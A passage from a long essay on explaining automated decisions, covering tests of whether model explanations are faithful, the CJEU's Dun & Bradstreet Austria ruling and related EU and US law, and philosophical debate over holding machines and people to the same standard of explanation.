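A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answers to similar questions. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong. By Fleisher's standard, the explanations therefore give some understanding.

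*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) found that explanations written after an answer scored higher for faithfulness than reasoning written before it, for all eight models tested. The scores were at least a third higher, and sometimes more than twice as high. One might expect the reverse, since reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer.

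The most direct check is to edit the photograph. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automates this. Its program picks out the visual features that a model's explanation cites, changes them with an image generator, and asks the model again. For the grey animal, it would make the ears stand up and check whether the model still answered "dog". On 120 questions about pictures, models often cited features that failed this test.

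A failed test doesn't prove that the ears had no effect, because the collar might have been enough to keep the label at "dog" without them. To find out, one would have to edit out the ears and the collar separately and then together. The test also checks only the features that an explanation mentions. If a model judges hair colour partly by gender and its explanation cites only the hair, changing the hair will change the label, and the explanation will pass even though it leaves out gender.

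## A refused phone contract: what the law requires

People whom a classifier turns down may have a legal right to know why. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to decide how good such an explanation must be.

### Very good credit and no contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. It did so because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit assessments.

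CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how it had reached its result. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more. It had already told CK her score and that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the court ruled that she couldn't understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had complied, although it had told CK nothing new.

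According to the information the company gave CK, her credit was very good, yet the operator had turned her down for bad credit. The refusal was apparently based on something other than what the company had described to her.

Saying that facts were weighted equally explains very little, even if it is true. Suppose a company scores three facts about each customer from 0 to 100 and averages the scores, and an operator accepts anyone with an average of 50 or more.

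| Fact | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 60 |
| Neighbourhood | 20 | 80 |
| Years at current address | 40 | 70 |
| Average | 40 | 70 |
| Outcome | refused | accepted |

The company gives the three facts equal weight for both customers, so the weighting can't explain why it refused only the first customer a phone.

CK took the city to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert said CK should receive the personal data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether EU law required this much disclosure.

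### Is there a right to an explanation?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must at least let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 lets people see the data that a company holds about them. When a company makes a decision described in Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

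Neither article uses the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, in the preamble, which is not itself law. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR would nevertheless create such a right in effect. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs related to the predictions, so that someone could find out which features mattered most, or whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. Other scholars, including Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi in 2017, replied that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. On their reading, a company might only have to describe in general how its system worked.

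The CJEU decided that the right to an explanation exists, because people can't effectively exercise their Article 22 right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The explanation has to cover both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned.

Dun & Bradstreet had obligations to CK, even though it hadn't refused anyone a contract, because of an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts, the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Without that ruling, a scoring company could deny having made a decision, and the operator could say that it didn't know how the score worked.

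### What the company owed her

Under the 2025 judgment, a company must give the person a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. But a company can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse for explaining nothing. It seems that a company can't lawfully leave this kind of decision to a model that nobody can explain.

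The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which people in the study by Binns and colleagues preferred to a comparison with a similar customer. For example, the first customer in the table could be told that she would have got her contract if her neighbourhood had scored 50 instead of 20. This explanation is short and easy to follow, and it reveals very little of the formula.

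She would also have got the contract if her years at the address had scored 70 instead of 40. Both statements are true, and the company might mention only the second. A customer told that she moved too recently will probably wait a few years, but one told that she lives in the wrong neighbourhood may well complain. The court referred to variation in the data "taken into account", which is a reason to cover all three facts, but it didn't explain how to choose which facts to cover when a model uses hundreds.

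The judges also said that if Dun & Bradstreet had given the operator a different assessment from the one it showed CK, she had a right to see the one the operator received. The company would then have to explain how it had produced that assessment and why it differed from the one based on equal weighting.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that no country may have such a blanket exception. A company that claims a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU does not settle disputes like CK's itself, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the Vienna court had to apply the ruling to her case.

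### The judgment and the four tests

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A company that invented a plausible reason would be breaking the law, even if the customer was satisfied. The CJEU was just as firm about usefulness to the audience, rejecting explanations that only an expert could follow. It was less strict about contrast. A statement of what would have changed the result explains why the company refused her rather than accepting her, but the CJEU said only that a national court could find this sufficient, which leaves room for other kinds of explanation.

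The judgment is weakest on whether the person can check the explanation she is given. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if companies could supply false information. The CJEU replied that CK could check her personal data under another part of Article 15, but it didn't say that she must receive enough information to test the explanation itself. She can therefore confirm how long she has lived at her address, but she can't confirm that this was what counted against her. A data protection authority is better placed to test the explanation, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from the company.

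This standard does not require the reason to be a good one. "You live in the wrong neighbourhood" could be a faithful and clear explanation of a decision that CK would be entitled to contest.

### If a person had refused her

If an employee had read CK's file and turned her down without using a score, these GDPR provisions wouldn't have required anyone to tell her why, though she could still have asked to see her data. Other laws do require some human decision-makers to give reasons. For example, Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions, whether or not it uses a computer to make them.

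Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, closes part of this gap. It covers decisions that a company or public body makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person has the final say. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

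It is hard to say when Article 86 takes effect. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, under the original wording reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). A week before that date, an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems in Annex III as 2 December 2027. The general date didn't change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), and Article 86 is outside the postponed sections. It has therefore probably applied formally since August 2026, but people are unlikely to be able to use it before December 2027, because it depends on a definition of "high-risk" that doesn't apply until then.

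The GDPR could also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Reasons for every refused loan

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her a statement of reasons, whether or not it used a computer to decide. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the statement must be specific, include the main reasons, and accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". That wording covers both a loan officer who considers an application and a model that scores it.

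The CFPB explained how this applies to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it held that lenders may not use a complex algorithm that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In 2023, it warned lenders against just ticking a reason on its sample form. In one of its examples, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops (Cooley, *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications*, 2023). "Purchasing history" would be too vague a reason, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or what she bought.

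In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, and that the withdrawals might not be final. It also complained that much of the guidance went beyond the law, but didn't criticise these two circulars in particular.

The duty itself comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it still applies. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) don't affect the duty to give reasons. One of them removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group even if the policy didn't mention that group. Applicants who suspect discrimination may now depend more on finding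 out what the lender actually considered. The CFPB has also said it is cutting back its enforcement, though other regulators and the states keep their own powers.

The table compares what someone could demand after a company refuses her a loan, leaving aside any other laws that might help her.

| Who refused the loan | GDPR | AI Act, probably from December 2027 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
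| A model alone | An explanation | Left to the GDPR | Specific reasons |
| An employee who nearly always follows a model's score | An explanation of the score | Left to the GDPR | Specific reasons |
| An employee who weighs the score against other things | Probably nothing | An explanation | Specific reasons |
| An employee alone | Nothing | Nothing | Specific reasons |

The last column is the same in every row, but the reasons in it are not equally easy to check. An inspector can rerun a model with a different surname on the application, but can't repeat a loan officer's decision that way.

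### Regulating the automation or the decision

CK's case makes it easy to criticise a duty to explain that depends on automation. She had a right to an explanation when she was refused a €10 phone contract, but the same two articles give no such right to someone whose mortgage application is rejected by an employee, even though he has far more at stake. Some philosophers also hold that the standard of explanation should depend on the stakes. Article 22 of the GDPR takes the stakes into account by covering only decisions with significant effects, but it doesn't cover equally significant decisions made by people.

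The legal scholar Sangchul Park describes a wider version of this dispute in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023). The EU bases its approach on the assumption that AI systems share certain causes of harm. The Commission listed these when it prepared the AI Act, including opacity, complexity, unpredictability and dependence on data. The rival approach, which Park associates with the US and the UK, is to regulate AI according to its use, on the assumption that it mostly reproduces problems each field already had.

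The rival approach looks better on the facts of CK's case. If the company used an equally weighted score, its method was hardly complex or unpredictable. CK couldn't understand it because the company wouldn't tell her more, and a secretive bank manager could have put her in the same position.

Still, a rule aimed at automation has a practical advantage here, because it applies to the company that built the score and knows how it works. A duty on whoever makes the final decision may fall on an operator that has seen only the score. The narrower rule is also less burdensome. Requiring reasons for every significant decision by a person would cover a landlord choosing between tenants, and would probably produce many stock phrases that nobody could check. A general duty is easier to apply to credit, because lenders keep files and use a fairly short list of factors.

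Either kind of duty can miss a fault that doesn't show up in a single decision. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems of automated decision-making?*, points out that explaining why somebody didn't get a benefit may reveal nothing about biased data or the influence of the company that supplied the system. A simulation by Goodman and Flaxman shows how this can happen. Everyone in it had a 95% chance of repaying a loan, whatever their race. The lender approved people only if it was confident that their chance was above 90%, and it had less data on the smaller group. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, none of them got a loan. The lender could truthfully tell each of them that its estimate was too uncertain, but they wouldn't learn from this that it was turning down everyone in their group.

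Park would keep special rules for AI but vary them by task. Systems that allocate things like loans would have to be fair and explainable, and those that help punish people would have to be accurate and explainable. For what Park calls cognitive AI, the aims are accuracy, robustness and privacy, with no mention of explanation. A classifier that names the animal in a photograph presumably belongs in that group, so it wouldn't have to be explainable.

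## The argument for one standard for people and machines

In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee thought this might mean delaying some uses of neural networks if they couldn't yet give such explanations. Judges' decisions also have a substantial impact on people's lives, but nobody proposes barring judges from hearing cases until they can meet the same standard.

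Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call it a double standard to demand more transparency from a machine than from a person who makes the same decision. They support a legal right to an explanation, but they reject the idea that the ideal explanation shows the machine's inner workings.

### The argument step by step

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

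1. The reasons people give for their decisions don't reveal the process that produced them.
2. We accept these reasons anyway, because they are good enough for practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do and whether it was right to do it.
3. Models that make or support such decisions can give reasons of the same kind.
4. How much explanation we demand should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

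We should therefore ask no more of a model than of a person in the same job. (Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, gets the argument down to two premises before attacking it.)

The claim about people's reasons is partly right. Shoppers couldn't say why they had picked a pair of stockings, but people choosing between homes described quite well how much weight they gave each feature. Zerilli and colleagues give the good example of a judge who says how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing, though nobody can see how she arrived at those weights. Their evidence about loans is weaker. It is one researcher's remark that lenders judge applicants largely by the first few seconds, so a well-groomed applicant does better than an unshaven one.

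To show why we accept such reasons, Zerilli and colleagues imagine a woman called Mary who stays in on a Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a home. This explains her evening very well, and a list of her brain states would not help a friend who wanted to know why she hadn't come out. In Dennett's terms, people want an explanation that cites beliefs and aims, not parts. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of official decisions take the same form. A judge has more beliefs to report than Mary does, and the law restricts which of them may count, but she too gives her reasons to people who want to know whether she decided rightly.

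This argument is convincing about how much detail an explanation needs, but not about whether the explanation has to be true. If Mary really stayed in to avoid somebody, "She's saving for a home" is false, even though it is short and about beliefs and aims. The CJEU treated these questions separately in CK's case. It agreed that a complex formula was the wrong thing to give her, but still required the company to describe what it had actually done with her data. Zerilli and colleagues describe people's reasons as useful sketches of something much more complicated in the brain. But a sketch has to resemble its subject at least roughly, and much of their own evidence suggests that people's reasons often don't.

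For models, they recommend the styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues used in their invented cases, especially the list of influences and the counterfactual. In one case, Sarah's car insurer could tell her that her night driving had counted against her, and that she would have got the cheapest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. A company can get such explanations by querying the model about cases close to hers, as LIME does, without examining its internal workings. These explanations resemble the reasons a judge gives for a sentence, and they are probably easier to check.

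The argument fits the grey animal less well, because Zerilli and colleagues distinguish practical reasoning from reasoning about what to believe, and "that's a dog" is a belief. But so little depends on the label that, under their rule about stakes, the person and the model would each need to give hardly any explanation.

### Scale, punishment and committees

Zerilli and colleagues consider several reasons to hold machines to a higher standard anyway. One is scale, since a single model can decide about millions of people. They reply that some people also have enormous power. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a leader who sends an army abroad affects every soldier's family. If a model's wider reach raises the stakes, a person with the same reach should meet the same standard.

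A rule that sets the standard of explanation by the stakes seems right in principle, but in practice it may lead to the higher standard for machines that it was meant to rule out. A loan officer may see a few hundred applicants a year, while a credit model may score most of the adults in a country. If reaching more people raises the stakes, the rule requires better explanations for the model's decisions than for the loan officer's.

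Another reason for a higher standard is that people who decide badly can lose their jobs or go to prison, which gives them an incentive to behave that models lack. Zerilli and colleagues answer that we need these threats only because people have motives that can lead them to act wrongly. On their view, punishment just brings people up to the level of machines. This may be true of the model, but the company selling it has motives too. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, had an interest in not explaining its score to CK, and fought a court case over it.

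Zerilli and colleagues also discuss committees, whose members have to justify their views to one another. In a well-known experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she gave a reason, even when the reason was only "because I have to make copies". Groups may therefore produce plenty of justifications but not good ones. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a photocopier queue is different from a parole board. Their better reply is that the comparison is unfair, because a committee is also more transparent than one person deciding alone.

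On bias, they answer that human prejudice is often intrinsic, meaning it is built into how someone processes information, so evidence against it may not change it. They think a model's biases come mostly from its data and are easier to correct. This distinction doesn't work for neural networks. Training data sets a network's weights, and the weights determine how it processes information, so a prejudice learned from data is intrinsic by their definition. A network may still be easier to retrain than a loan officer, but someone has to find the prejudice before correcting it.

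Their rule about stakes leads to two kinds of check, for people and machines alike. For sensitive work such as parole decisions and medical screening, they want certification and regular monitoring of results, which could include independent reviews and published reasons. They call this the Rolls-Royce standard. For a system that ranks web pages, certification before sale may be enough, much as we trust some professionals because they have a degree.

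They allow one exception. If machines became much more accurate and much less discriminatory than people, a double standard would probably be justified, because there is little point in adopting a machine that is no better than the person it replaces. They don't think this exception justifies demanding better explanations from machines, since, as far as they knew in 2019, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. This now looks like the weakest point in their argument, because researchers can edit a photograph and run a classifier on it again, switch off a single neuron, or retrain a model without one of its examples, but they can't do these things to a person. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, are among those who defend a double standard outright.

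### Recognising a handwritten 2

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar argument in 2018 with a simpler example. People can't explain exactly how they decide whether a scribble is the digit 2, yet nobody minds.

Jessica Hullman (2021), in *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse your uninterpretable model*, reports a reply by a fellow blogger, Keith. He accepts that people can't say why they see a 2, but says this gives us no reason to stop trying to understand models. He argues that human thought is part of reality, which may always be too complex for us, whereas a model is an abstraction that somebody made. Navigators, for example, can plan a short trip using triangles on a flat plane, which they understand perfectly well even though they don't fully understand the physical world.

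Hullman isn't sure what to make of the distinction, and neither the example of the unit nor that of the triangle settles it. She points out that a single unit in a neural network is a fairly simple abstraction, but thinking about it may not help anyone understand what the whole network does. People made the network without choosing each of its weights.

The reply is stronger as a point about choice. A lender can choose a model simple enough to understand, but has no such option with a loan officer. Keith adds that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when each input is meaningful on its own, as income is. One reader of the post, who was estimating the fire risk of individual electricity poles, found that a simple statistical model did as well as the complicated ones the team preferred.

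A pixel means very little by itself, and Keith concedes that in some areas simple models don't yet match opaque ones. The prototype networks that come close on photographs still use an opaque network to compare the patches. So a lender has a poor excuse for using an opaque model when a simple one would do, but someone building a classifier for dogs or handwritten 2s has a better excuse.

### How well do you understand a judge?

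People's decisions are hard to explain, yet they worry us less than machines' decisions do. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner suspected in *The Human Black-Box* (2022) that this is because we think we understand other people's decisions better than we do.

Three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online, adapted a method that psychologists had used to study how well people understand gadgets. People tend to think they know how a device works until they have to explain it in detail, and then their confidence drops. The size of the drop measures how much they had overestimated their understanding. In the experiments, some participants considered how a judge assesses the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, how a recruiter assesses a video interview, or how a radiologist diagnoses arthritis from a scan. Others considered an algorithm doing the same job. Everyone rated their understanding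 from 1 to 7, but half had to write out a detailed explanation first.

| Who or what decides | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
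| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People overestimated their understanding in every case, but by much more when a human rather than an algorithm made the decision. After trying to explain the process, they rated their understanding of the judge and of the algorithm almost the same. The difference was clearer for the recruiter, whom they still thought they understood better than the algorithm.

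Bonezzi and colleagues thought this happened because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that others make it the same way. They tested this with another 400 people, telling some that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend and others that ordinary people find it very hard. Those who heard it was easy overestimated their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for those who heard it was hard. The message did not significantly change how much they overestimated their understanding of the algorithm.

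In a further experiment, some people first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. This cut their overestimate of how well they understood radiologists from 1.06 points to 0.36, while writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no significant effect.

So part of the extra demand on machines probably comes from a mistake about people. This is a problem for anyone who distrusts models only because judges are easier to understand. But the demand could still be justified. Someone who realises that she doesn't understand judges could ask less of algorithms or more of judges, and the experiments don't show which she should do. They also measured how well people felt they understood a decision-maker they knew almost nothing about, not how well they could understand one if given access to it.

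Bonezzi and colleagues end by suggesting that it may harm society to hold "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms to a higher standard than the people they replace. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out that much depends on whether the algorithms are more accurate, and called for clear evidence of this in hiring, healthcare and punishment. It also said that a solid record of good decisions would ease people's worries about an algorithm, as it does for a person.

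### Aspirin and the good record

Some philosophers go further and say that a good enough record can replace an explanation. Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century without being sure why it works. Doctors were justified in using both drugs because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

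Explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it coming back. The theory was plausible and easy to explain, but a series of clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong. London adds that a doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often relies on associations she couldn't spell out. He concludes that preferring a simpler, less accurate model just because we can follow it is a "lethal prejudice".

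He thinks a model needs more than a high score to be trusted. He wants developers to test it on data from different places, compare it with current practice in trials on real patients, and keep checking it afterwards. Doctors should then use it only for the task on which it passed, much as regulators approve a drug for a particular illness. Many explainable models would fail this standard.

The dispute in medicine continues. A 2025 review of the arguments, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

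### Justifying a place in the queue

A model's good record can't settle every question about a decision. Even if a model predicts perfectly who will survive a kidney transplant, people can still disagree about who should get the kidney. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) therefore argue that people can trust a model they don't understand as long as it is reliable and its decisions are also justifiable, meaning that somebody can give good enough ethical reasons for how it distributes benefits and harms.

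In an example from Babic and colleagues, a model ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. A method like LIME might show which facts about him lowered his place. Babic and colleagues think he is instead owed moral reasons for his place, such as need, the chance of success and the years of life he would gain. It is hard to see what those reasons could be for this ranking.

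They compare this to an appeal. An appeal judge examines whether the reasons in the written decision are sound (the normative reasons). She doesn't try to find out what really moved the trial judge (the motivating reasons), which may include a bias toward the police. Babic and colleagues want us to judge models the same way, partly because they think current methods can't reveal what produced a model's classification.

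Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *All you need is…. justification* that showing why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions than revealing how an algorithm works.

The correction is useful because a perfectly faithful explanation can describe an outrageous decision. But Babic and colleagues dismiss explanations too quickly. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate account of a model can help doctors understand how it behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. This last benefit suggests that explanation and justification are less separate than Babic and colleagues make them.

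One of their own examples also supports the opposite conclusion. They imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this system would make people trust it less, so they conclude that understanding isn't enough for trust. That's true, but people *should* trust this system less, and they found that out by understanding it. If the system were opaque, patients with red sports cars would simply do a little worse than expected. Each would probably get a respectable justification, since there are always good reasons to give a scarce kidney to somebody else. To find the fault from the results, someone would have to think of comparing patients by the colour of their cars.

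The appeal court example has a similar limit. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter even if the judge's written reasons were sound. So the judge's motive is relevant, at least when it is bad enough. A loan model that refuses people because of their surnames is like the bribed judge, and somebody has to be able to find out that it is doing so.

They acknowledge leaving some questions unsettled, including how to weigh one moral theory against another and which decisions need a justification. They don't think a machine should write the justifications, at least for now, so each one needs a person who can reason about ethics and has time to do it.

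### The model that learned that asthma is good for you

The best-known case against relying on a good record comes from a project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer.

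Neural networks were best at predicting which patients would die. On one set of patients, a network had an 86% chance of giving a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. But the researchers had also trained a system that produced readable rules, and one rule was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

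Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals knew about the danger and usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have fixed this, for instance by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they gave up on the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Perhaps pregnant women had also received extra care, and a network would send them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered patients' risk, but anyone could see that error and correct it by changing one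 number.

Would testing have caught the problem? Testers usually run a model on patients who weren't in its training data and compare its predictions with what happened to them. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25 in 100 would die at home. These numbers are invented, but any with the same pattern would illustrate the same point.

| Model and situation | Predicted deaths per 100 asthmatics | Actual deaths |
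|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tested on old records | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty model, used to send patients home | 5 | 25 |
| Corrected model, tested on old records | 25 | 5 |

The faulty model passes the test perfectly, but the corrected one fails it. More records from the same hospitals, or from others that treat asthma the same way, would only make the faulty model look better. In his 2017 talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana pointed out that collecting the right data would be unethical, because someone would have to withhold care from people with asthma to see how many died.

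London discusses this case and thinks it supports him. He argues that the model was right about who dies given normal care, and that the mistake was to use it for a different question. With full records of each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He is right about where the mistake lay, but somebody had to notice that there were two questions, and according to Caruana, people noticed mainly because they could read the rules.

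A trial of the kind London recommends might have exposed the fault, but only after some patients had died of it. It could also have missed the fault. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in a trial have asthma. If sending those 100 home causes 20 deaths, but the model's better decisions about the other 900 prevent 25, total deaths fall by 5 and the trial looks like a success. To find the fault, the researchers would have to count the asthmatic patients separately, and they would need a reason to do so.

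An easier way is to give the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and see that the predicted risk is lower with asthma. The pneumonia data had only 46 features, so a tester could vary each one without suspecting asthma in particular. A computer could also manage the 1,035 pairs of features. This test uses Woodward's method of explaining an outcome by intervening on its causes. It shows what the prediction depends on, whereas checking the network's record shows only how often it is right.

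Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so that doctors can view each score as a graph. In data on 14,199 patients, the model found the asthma pattern again. It also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, and they suspect the same cause. The readable model was slightly more accurate than the four others they compared it with, although this time they didn't include a neural network.

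Asking for a justification would have helped with some patients. A doctor who had to justify sending an asthmatic patient home would see that the asthma was a reason not to. But if the patient was also 30 years old with a normal temperature, the doctor could write a good justification without mentioning asthma, and never find out that the model had counted it in the patient's favour.

The case is a weaker objection to Zerilli and colleagues, who never said that a good record was enough. The list of influences they recommend would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which would have alarmed any doctor who read it, and nobody would have needed to see inside the network. However, the list would have to reflect the model's actual influences accurately, and it would have to include asthma even when other facts made a more appealing explanation. People's explanations of their own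 decisions often fail to meet either requirement.

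## The arguments for asking more of machines

The rule about asthma protected patients only because it accurately described what the model had learned. People often can't describe their own decisions so accurately, and some philosophers conclude that a model should do better than a person. They give several arguments, which support rather different demands.

### One bad sensor

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) begin with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed all 189 people on board in October 2018. The plane had an automatic stability system that relied on a single sensor to measure its angle. The sensor gave a false reading that the nose was too high, so the system pushed the nose down.

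Zerilli and colleagues prefer explanations in terms of beliefs and aims. In those terms, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. But an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash needs a design-level explanation, which would show that one faulty sensor was enough to cause this false "belief". Many other designs could have produced the same "belief", and each would need a different repair.

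Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people's behaviour sometimes has to be explained by the workings of the brain. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the right explanation is the disorder, not a wish to insult anybody. But scientists can rarely explain a human decision this way, whereas engineers can often inspect an algorithm and change it.

Another premise, which Zerilli and colleagues also accept, is that important decisions should be as transparent as possible without excessive drawbacks. The final premise is that people are more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does, because they can design algorithms as they like. Algorithms should therefore meet a higher standard by default, though large enough drawbacks could override this.

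The crash is a weaker precedent for neural networks than it seems. Engineers wrote the stability system's rules, so they could look up the one that brought the plane down. An image classifier's developers don't choose its individual weights. They choose the training photographs and can retrain it, but this gives them much less control than writing the rules would.

Whether this is a double standard is also debatable. "As transparent as possible at a reasonable cost" is a single rule, and it is stricter for models only because more transparency is possible for them. Zerilli and colleagues could accept it and still hold people and machines to the same principle, but they would have to give up the conclusion that explanations of a model need only provide the kind of reasons people give.

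### A feature with no name

The second argument concerns a network that detects dogs from 1,200 pixel values. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine that one of its decisive features is

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the value of one pixel. Doubling the first value multiplies the feature by 128, and doubling the second divides it by 8. Anyone can therefore calculate how the feature responds to a change, but there is no word for what it measures. We can't say that the network "believes" dogs have four legs, or that it believes anything else about dogs. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations by beliefs and aims don't apply to such a network, which leaves only explanations of its design.

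A counterfactual explanation doesn't solve the problem. Perhaps the network would have answered "dog" if the second pixel had been blue, but that pixel may make no difference in the next photograph. On Dennett's theory, we should credit a system with a belief only if doing so helps predict what it will do, and crediting the network with a belief about the second pixel mostly wouldn't help.

Later work on image networks weakens this argument. The formula is invented, and the units researchers have examined don't look much like it. Many units in InceptionV1 respond to things with ordinary names, such as curves and dogs' heads, and Cammarata reports that nearly every neuron in the last layer of later designs is easy to interpret. If a network adds up evidence from an ear detector and a snout detector, its developers can at least say which evidence it used.

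The argument still has some force, because researchers have mislabeled neurons, and a unit that responds to ears is not a belief about ears. But it depends on networks being impossible to interpret, and there is now less reason to think this is true of ordinary image classifiers.

It also matters less for decisions about people. A credit model's inputs already have names, such as income, so its owner can report that a higher income would have changed the result, even if the arithmetic in between is strange. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, points out that such an explanation needs only a dependable link between input and output, not beliefs connecting the two.

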